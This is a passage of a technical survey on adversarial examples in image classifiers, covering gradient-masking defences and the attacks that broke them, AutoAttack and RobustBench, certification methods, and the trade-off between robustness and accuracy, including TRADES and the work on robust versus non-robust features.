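Adversarial weight perturbation applies the min-max idea a second time, to the weights themselves. Before each update, it looks for a small change $v$ to the weights that raises the loss on the attacked images as much as possible, and it trains the network to keep the loss low despite that change:

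$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v \in V} \; \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \, \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta + v, \, x_i + \delta_i, \, y_i) ,$$

where $V$ is a small region around zero. This favours weights in flat parts of the loss surface, where nearby weights do about equally well. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) found that the surface became steadily sharper after the peak in robust accuracy, just as the gap between training and test images widened. Training methods that produced flatter surfaces also had smaller gaps. A small gap is not enough by itself, however, because a network that withstands few attacks on its training images can have one too.

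## 2017 to 2021: telling a robust network from a failed attack

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and many defences published between 2016 and 2020 scored well because the attacks used to test them missed adversarial examples. One successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, but proving the claim requires ruling out every possible attack. Certificates do this and so give a lower bound, but for large networks that bound was usually too weak to show whether the network was robust, and most of the progress came from better attacks.

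### The Carlini–Wagner loss

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a first network at a temperature of, say, 100 and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The developer then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and deploys it at a temperature of 1.

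Carlini and Wagner found that the change of temperature mainly hid the gradient. Because the softmax divides the logits by 100 during training, the network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482 in the distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one. Logits this large cause trouble for the cross-entropy loss, whose input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \, \nabla_x z_i .$$

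Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct. Multiplying all three by 200 leaves the predicted class unchanged, but the second class's probability falls to about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero and rounds the first class's probability to one. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never moves. The network is as easy to fool as before, but the gradient no longer shows the attacker how to change the input.

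Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids the problem by working on the logits directly. For a target class $t$, it minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x + \delta), \qquad f = \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t, \; -\kappa \Big),$$

where $c$ balances the size of the perturbation against success. The expression $\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t$ is the lead that the strongest other class has over the target, so it is positive until the attack succeeds. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target must get before the attack stops pushing. For an untargeted attack, PGD can maximize $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the answer is wrong.

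They tested seven candidate losses on MNIST and chose this one. With random target classes, a loss based on the target's probability succeeded on only 55% of the images, because that probability barely changes near the original image. Cross-entropy succeeded on all of them, since this network was not distilled, but its perturbations averaged 4.35 in L2 length, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin.

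The attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average L2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This made the attack somewhat harder on CIFAR-10, but the average L-infinity perturbation there was still only 0.023, or about six brightness levels.

Much simpler checks would also have shown that the defence failed. Dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax made the older L-BFGS attack work again. Adversarial examples made with a high $\kappa$ on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one, and Carlini and Wagner recommended this transfer test for all new defences.

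### How defences hide gradients

The same problem soon turned up in many other defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper presented a defence as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, caused by steps with no useful derivative, randomness, or very long chains of computation.

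Thermometer encoding is an example of a step with no useful derivative. It turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation, runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence is a preprocessing step $g$ that changes the image only slightly, such as JPEG compression, the substitute can simply be the identity function:

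$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u) \,\Big|_{u = g(x)} .$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors are small enough for the search to succeed. Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes worked much less well or not at all.

Randomness hides the gradient in a different way. One ImageNet defence enlarged each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random. A gradient computed for one size and position may not help with the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many random draws $\tau$:

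$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[ f(\tau(x)) \big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[ \nabla_x f(\tau(x)) \big] .$$

The defence's developers had considered an attack over many random patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials. Another defence randomly switched off units inside the network, and averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat it.

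Purification defences, which clean an image before classifying it, can involve long chains of computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like, to replace the input with a more probable image nearby. Backpropagating through the many steps this takes makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can use a smooth substitute again, as Athalye and colleagues did against PixelDefend, or search over a different variable. If the defence projects every image onto the set that a generator can produce, the attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is the generator, and searches over $z$. A perfect projection leaves such an image unchanged, so the attacker does not have to differentiate through the projection.

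| Defence | What hides the gradient | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Step with no useful derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | Steps with no useful derivative, randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Long chain of computation | 46% | 9% |

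Athalye and colleagues report completely defeating six of the seven defences that relied on masking and partly defeating the other, Defense-GAN, a purification defence for MNIST. The search over $z$ found adversarial examples that would defeat a perfect projection, but the real projection was imperfect and altered them. A second attack, which used a smooth substitute, succeeded 45% of the time.

The two papers that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. Mądry's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy, in line with what its developers had reported. The other network was trained on adversarial examples from an earlier model and from one-step attacks. It kept only 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget, but its developers had reported about the same figure because they had also used a strong attack.

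Adding a masking defence to PGD training could make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under the new attack, well below the accuracy of PGD training alone. The network had been trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding, so it gained little robustness to stronger attacks.

### Signs of masking and adaptive attacks

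Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- A larger epsilon does not give the attacker more successes.

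None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working. For instance, a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information and use a black-box method, so it should do at least as well. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed the second sign, since examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every kind of masking, so a defence can show none of them and still depend on masking. Their main concern was defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

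A better test is an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. Athalye and colleagues see no point in limiting the attacker's computation to, say, a few thousand steps, because slowing an attack down does not make a network more robust. They also recommend running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image. If two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the images, each one alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.

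By 2020, most developers were attempting adaptive attacks on their own defences, often without success. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

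### AutoAttack

A few weeks later, Croce and Hein (2020) nonetheless proposed an automatic test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They intended it as a minimum standard for new defences, because many evaluations had failed for ordinary reasons such as a badly chosen step size. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

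Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, which can cross the whole ball, and adds some momentum from the previous step:

$$u_{k+1} = \Pi\big( x_k + \eta \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)) \big),$$
$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big( x_k + 0.75\,(u_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1}) \big).$$

With a budget of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size $\eta$ if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. This lets the attack explore the ball with large steps before refining the best result with smaller ones.

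The first Auto-PGD attack maximizes cross-entropy. The second uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the Carlini–Wagner margin, and the denominator cancels the scale of the logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the loss is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if a developer multiplies every logit by 200. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which covers all of them on CIFAR-10.

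FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves the image towards it, again for nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that help, using at most 5,000 queries to the model.

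Croce and Hein's tests on five CIFAR-10 networks, all at a budget of about 8/255, show the value of combining attacks. One is Mądry's PGD-trained network, and the others come from papers whose first authors were Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and Wang.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
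| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Wang | 92.8% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |

Cross-entropy failed almost completely on the Atzmon and Pang networks. Ordinary PGD with this loss left the Atzmon network at 78.9% accuracy with every step size tried, because nearly all entries of the gradient were exactly zero. Dividing the network's logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective. The Xiao network is a discontinuous function of its input, so even the scale-free loss did poorly on it and FAB found no adversarial examples. Only Square Attack came close to the combined result.

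The choice of loss function affected the attack's strength more than the choice of step size. Averaged over 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, the best setting of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left 54.8% accuracy, and Auto-PGD with the same loss left 54.0%. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered this to 48.5%. The Carlini–Wagner loss was nearly as effective on average, at 49.5%, but was up to 21 points worse on individual networks.

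Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, and AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The figures for the remaining network differed by only 0.03 points, and its developers had used a far more computationally intensive version of PGD with 180 restarts. AutoAttack also gave lower figures for all nine randomized models tested, by more than 10 points in seven cases. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, wrongly puts the gap at more than 10 points in most cases, when only about a quarter of the deterministic networks had a gap that large.

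The ranking also changed. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at exactly 8/255, 15 were less robust than Mądry's network from 2017, including several with much higher reported scores. The most robust ones all used some form of adversarial training.

On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 88.6%, while both versions of Auto-PGD left it at 90.6%. This is a mild form of the second sign of masking, and it appeared in a network trained on PGD.

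### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, made AutoAttack the common measure. The leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations by 2021. Its organizers run AutoAttack themselves and require a public paper and the network's weights. If the weights are missing, they mark the result as unverified and may later remove it.

They also exclude models whose input gradients are generally zero, models that give random outputs, and models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. These three types closely match the three causes of masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. The organizers accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard against unusual defences, but they preferred this to listing scores that no standard attack can check. They said they would relax the rules if reliable tests became available.

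AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that follows the rules. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on the Xiao network from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard also accepts lower accuracy figures from outside attacks and displays the lowest known.

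For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the remaining uncertainty seems small. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best attacks submitted by 2021 differed by 0.03 points. But agreement between attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, because they may all miss adversarial examples for the same images.

### Exact answers for small networks

The exact solver that Tjeng and colleagues developed turns the attacker's problem into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which output $v = \max(u, 0)$ for an input $u$. If $u$ lies between a negative lower bound $l$ and a positive upper bound $h$, the solver adds a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1 and requires

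$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge u, \qquad v \le h a, \qquad v \le u - l(1 - a) .$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $v = u$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $v = 0$. The solver then looks for an input in the ball that gives some wrong class a higher score than the correct one. If the constraints have no solution, the network is robust on that image.

The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case each undecided unit, meaning one that could be on or off within the ball, doubles the number of on-off patterns to search. Tjeng's group made the search practical by first proving that most units stay on or stay off throughout the ball. In one network with 48,064 units, only about 312 were undecided for a typical image.

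Training strongly affects how many units remain undecided. A small convolutional network trained on PGD attacks had about 546 undecided units out of 4,804, and the solver took 136 seconds per image. The same design trained with provable bounds had 121 and took 3.5 seconds. This is one reason exact checks are hardest on the PGD-trained networks that researchers most want to check.

The next table compares the error found by PGD with the solver's answer and the best earlier certificate. A range means the solver ran out of time on some images. The first three networks classify MNIST digits, and the last two CIFAR-10 images.

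| Network and L-infinity radius | Error found by PGD | Solver's answer | Earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, fully connected, 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | at most 15.41% |
| PGD-trained, convolutional, 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | none |
| Trained with one type of provable bound, 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | at most 34.77% |
| Trained with another type of provable bound, 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | at most 53.59% |
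| Same type of bound, larger network, 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | at most 78.52% |

On the first network, PGD was off by 0.7 points and the certificate by 5.7, so PGD was much more accurate. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, PGD was off by between 0.8 and 2.0 points. These errors are much smaller than those AutoAttack exposed, which suggests that PGD is fairly accurate when nothing hides the gradient. However, the evidence comes only from small or weak networks, and the one in the last row misclassified 72.9% of unmodified images.

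### Certificates for larger networks

Incomplete methods give up exactness for speed. The simplest, interval bounds, replaces every number in the network with a range and pushes the ranges through one layer at a time. If each input to a weighted sum can vary by $\epsilon$, the sum can vary by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ in either direction. A ReLU turns the range $[l, h]$ into $[\max(l, 0), \max(h, 0)]$. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, the network is certainly robust on that image. The ranges tend to be too wide because the method does not track how numbers are related. Suppose two units both copy a pixel that can vary by 0.1 and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2.

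Training a network for tight bounds can nearly close the gap between its proved robust accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained this way, whose developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a radius of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is within 0.64 points of the proved bound. It was also the most robust MNIST network in their tests.

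Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size. Instead of classifying an image once, it classifies many copies with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is about 0.58. The method estimates $p$ from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of absolute certainty. It also suits L2 much better than L-infinity. To cover the whole L-infinity ball of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74.

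### Re-evaluations up to 2026

Some recent work studies the path of an attack to learn more than its final result shows. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, at radii of 0.1 and 0.2. Under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.2, the version trained at 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 8.4% and the version trained at 0.2 had 68.2%. But their average losses during the attack were similar, ending at 0.39 and 0.44. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness and that the step at which each image is first misclassified is a better one.

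The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the loss curves at a radius of 0.1. At that radius the two networks had similar robust accuracies, 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar losses. The experiment does show that the result of an attack at one radius is weak evidence of robustness at a larger one. Durgule also found that the direction of the gradient changed much more between early steps in the network trained at 0.2. This could be a sign of masking, and it is hard to know whether the 68.2% is accurate without running AutoAttack.

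Purification defences returned with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The defence adds noise to an image, lets the diffusion model remove it and classifies the result. This combines randomness with a long chain of computation, so both of the old problems apply. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had used incorrect gradients and too few random draws. After they corrected both, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. A separate group reached the same conclusion with an attack framework called DiffHammer.

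Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, an adversarial training method, can mask gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and weightings of its loss. Another group found that one term of an attack's loss can dominate the gradient and misdirect the search. Their attack, which separates the terms, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

A certificate can be wrong if the software that computes it has a bug. SoundnessBench, a set of tests for neural network verifiers, revealed bugs in three established programs.

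## 2018 to 2019: the argument that robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training held up under the strongest attacks, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images, by 7.9 points in the case of Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network. In 2018, a team that included Mądry argued that for some kinds of data no training method can avoid this loss, even with better optimization or more images. The idea is still widely accepted. In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues described the trade-off as known.

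### Few images and many images

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) starts from the popular view that adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of data augmentation. Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images, so that the network learns to give the original and the copy the same label. PGD supplies the alterations that raise the network's loss most, so training on them should improve clean accuracy, as FGSM training had done on MNIST in 2014.

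To test this, they trained networks on different numbers of images. With few images, adversarial training did raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and with enough images the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than ordinary ones. This fits what Kurakin's group had suggested earlier, that attacked images act as a regularizer, which helps mainly when a network would otherwise overfit.

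The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with the full training set. An ordinary network had 92.2% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy at any of these L-infinity budgets.

| Budget | Clean, attacked images only | Clean, half of each batch unmodified | Robust, attacked images only | Robust, half of each batch unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 88.3% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
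| 8/255 | 79.6% | 84.7% | 41.9% | 37.6% |

Clean accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew. Mixing unmodified images into the training batches recovered some of the lost accuracy, but robust accuracy dropped by a similar amount. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only at larger budgets. It was 99.3% with ordinary training, 99.4% with a budget of 0.1 and 97.4% with a budget of 0.3.

### A model in which the cost is unavoidable

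Tsipras and colleagues then constructed a simple classification problem in which they could prove that the trade-off exists. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d + 1$ numbers, which they call features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1 - p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1) .$$

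With $p = 0.95$, the feature $x_1$ gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ features is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label. If $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of one such feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

Together, however, the weak features are more informative than $x_1$. The average of 10,000 of them has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches $y$ 99.87% of the time. Training for clean accuracy therefore favors classifiers that use this average.

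Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06. The attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which turns its mean from $0.03y$ into $-0.03y$. The accuracy of the classifier that averages the weak features falls to 0.13%. A change of 0.06 is small compared with the features' standard deviation of 1. It also can't reverse the sign of $x_1$, so a classifier that uses $x_1$ alone stays 95% accurate under the attack.

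### The theorem

A classifier could combine $x_1$ and the weak features in some cleverer way, but Tsipras and colleagues proved that no combination escapes the trade-off. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$, and the attacker's L-infinity budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

At $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

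The proof depends on inputs for which $x_1$ and the weak features point to different classes. Without an attack, this happens only when $x_1$ is wrong, which is 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, so it can agree with $x_1$ on at most a fifth of these. Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class, so they disagree with $x_1$ whenever $x_1$ is right, which is 95% of the time. These inputs have exactly the same distribution as the unattacked inputs where the two disagree, so the classifier again agrees with $x_1$ at most a fifth of the time. They therefore contribute at most 19% (a fifth of 95%) to its accuracy under attack. On the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, $x_1$ and the weak features all point to the wrong class. A classifier that predicted the opposite class when they all agree would gain a little there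 but lose far more on clean data.

The bound is tight at one end, since the classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches 95% in both standard and robust accuracy. The attack in the proof shifts every weak feature by the same amount and does not depend on the classifier.

More data would not help, because the theorem applies to every possible classifier, including one built with complete knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues contrast this with a 2018 model by Schmidt and colleagues, in which a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists and can be learned with enough data, although learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one.

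Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta$ of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.04 for 10,000 features), a linear support vector machine trained in the ordinary way has a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training instead gives the weak features zero weight, and both accuracies equal $p$. Under an L-infinity attack, a feature helps a linear classifier only if its average agreement with the label is larger than $\epsilon$. They saw this threshold in linear classifiers trained to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no relation to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a certain level.

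### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave developers a way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They started by splitting a network's robust error, which is 100% minus its robust accuracy, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error} .$$

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary. Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was 41.5%.

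This equation is true by definition and does not imply that reducing one error must increase the other. Zhang and colleagues gave an example where it does. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. This example is harsher than the usual image problem because the correct class itself changes inside the $\epsilon$-ball.

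An error count has no useful gradient, so their training method, TRADES, replaces each part with a smooth loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big( p(x), \, p(x + \delta) \big) \Big] .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for $x$, and $D$ measures how much two such lists differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $D$, which is zero when the lists match. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second, weighted by $\beta$, rewards answers that stay the same throughout the ball. Zhang and colleagues, who write $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$, proved for the two-class case that a loss of this form gives an upper limit on how far robust error exceeds the lowest achievable natural error. They also proved that no better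 limit of this kind holds for every dataset.

The attack in TRADES searches for an image whose output differs from the network's output on the clean image, rather than one the network gets wrong, as in PGD training. The second term therefore needs no label. At the clean image, the two outputs being compared are identical and the gradient of $D$ is zero, so TRADES adds a tiny amount of random noise before the first PGD step.

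Zhang and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and measured robust accuracy with 20 PGD steps at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

At higher values of $\beta$, each point of robust accuracy gained meant losing more clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4.3, whereas raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 1.0 point and reduced clean accuracy by 2.1. The trade-off also depended on the dataset. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

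On the larger network that Mądry's group had used, TRADES reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy with $\beta = 1$, and 84.9% and 56.6% with $\beta = 6$. Mądry's training method reached 87.3% and 47.0% in the same comparison. With $\beta = 1$, TRADES did better on both measures, so at least part of the loss in accuracy researchers had seen in 2017 was avoidable. Varying $\beta$ traces the trade-off curve for one training method, network and dataset, and a better method could move the whole curve.

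### Robust and non-robust features

The theorem of 2018 concerned invented data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same structure in real photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so under attack:

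$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, y f(x) \,\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x + \delta) \Big] > 0 .$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. In the model from 2018, an attack of 0.06 lowers the average agreement of $x_1$ from 0.90 to 0.84 and that of a weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03.

Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both reduce the loss. Ilyas and colleagues therefore proposed that many adversarial examples work by changing non-robust features that predict the class of real images but mean nothing to people. The competing view was that adversarial examples exploit accidents of a particular network, which have no connection to how real images differ.

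### Learning from images with the wrong labels

They tested this by constructing a training set in which only the perturbations carried correct information:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network predict that class, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
4. Store the attacked image with the wrong class as its label.
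5. Train a new network in the ordinary way on these images alone, and test it on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every bird carried the label "cat" and every deer the label "dog". They repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet, sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish, with an L2 budget of 3. The table gives the accuracy on unmodified test images.

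| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, nearly every label in the new sets looks wrong. The next-class version is the more convincing test because the visible content of its images is misleading. A network that learned from the visible deer in this set would label every deer in the test set a dog. But the new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content.

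The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead. The new network trained on the perturbed images gave the shifted label for 65.5% of the test images and the correct one for only 5.8%. The robust network's perturbations evidently contained little of the predictive information in the ordinary network's perturbations.

The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that changes those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set and found that the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

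### Removing the non-robust features

The opposite experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations in its next-to-last layer, $g(x)$, for each CIFAR-10 training image $x$. They then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its activations matched:

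$$\min_{x_r} \; \| g(x_r) - g(x) \|_2 .$$

The resulting image, $x_r$, kept the label of $x$. It contained the features that the robust network used for $x$, while anything left over from the random starting image was unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they built a similar set from an ordinary network's activations.

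| Training | Clean | Robust, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the altered images produced a partly robust network, so neither the network design nor the training algorithm makes fragility inevitable. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps, and others using Carlini and Wagner's loss, lowered accuracy by no more than two points. The network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Some of its robustness did not carry over from the altered images to real ones. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 62.5% on altered versions of the test images and 48.3% on the originals.

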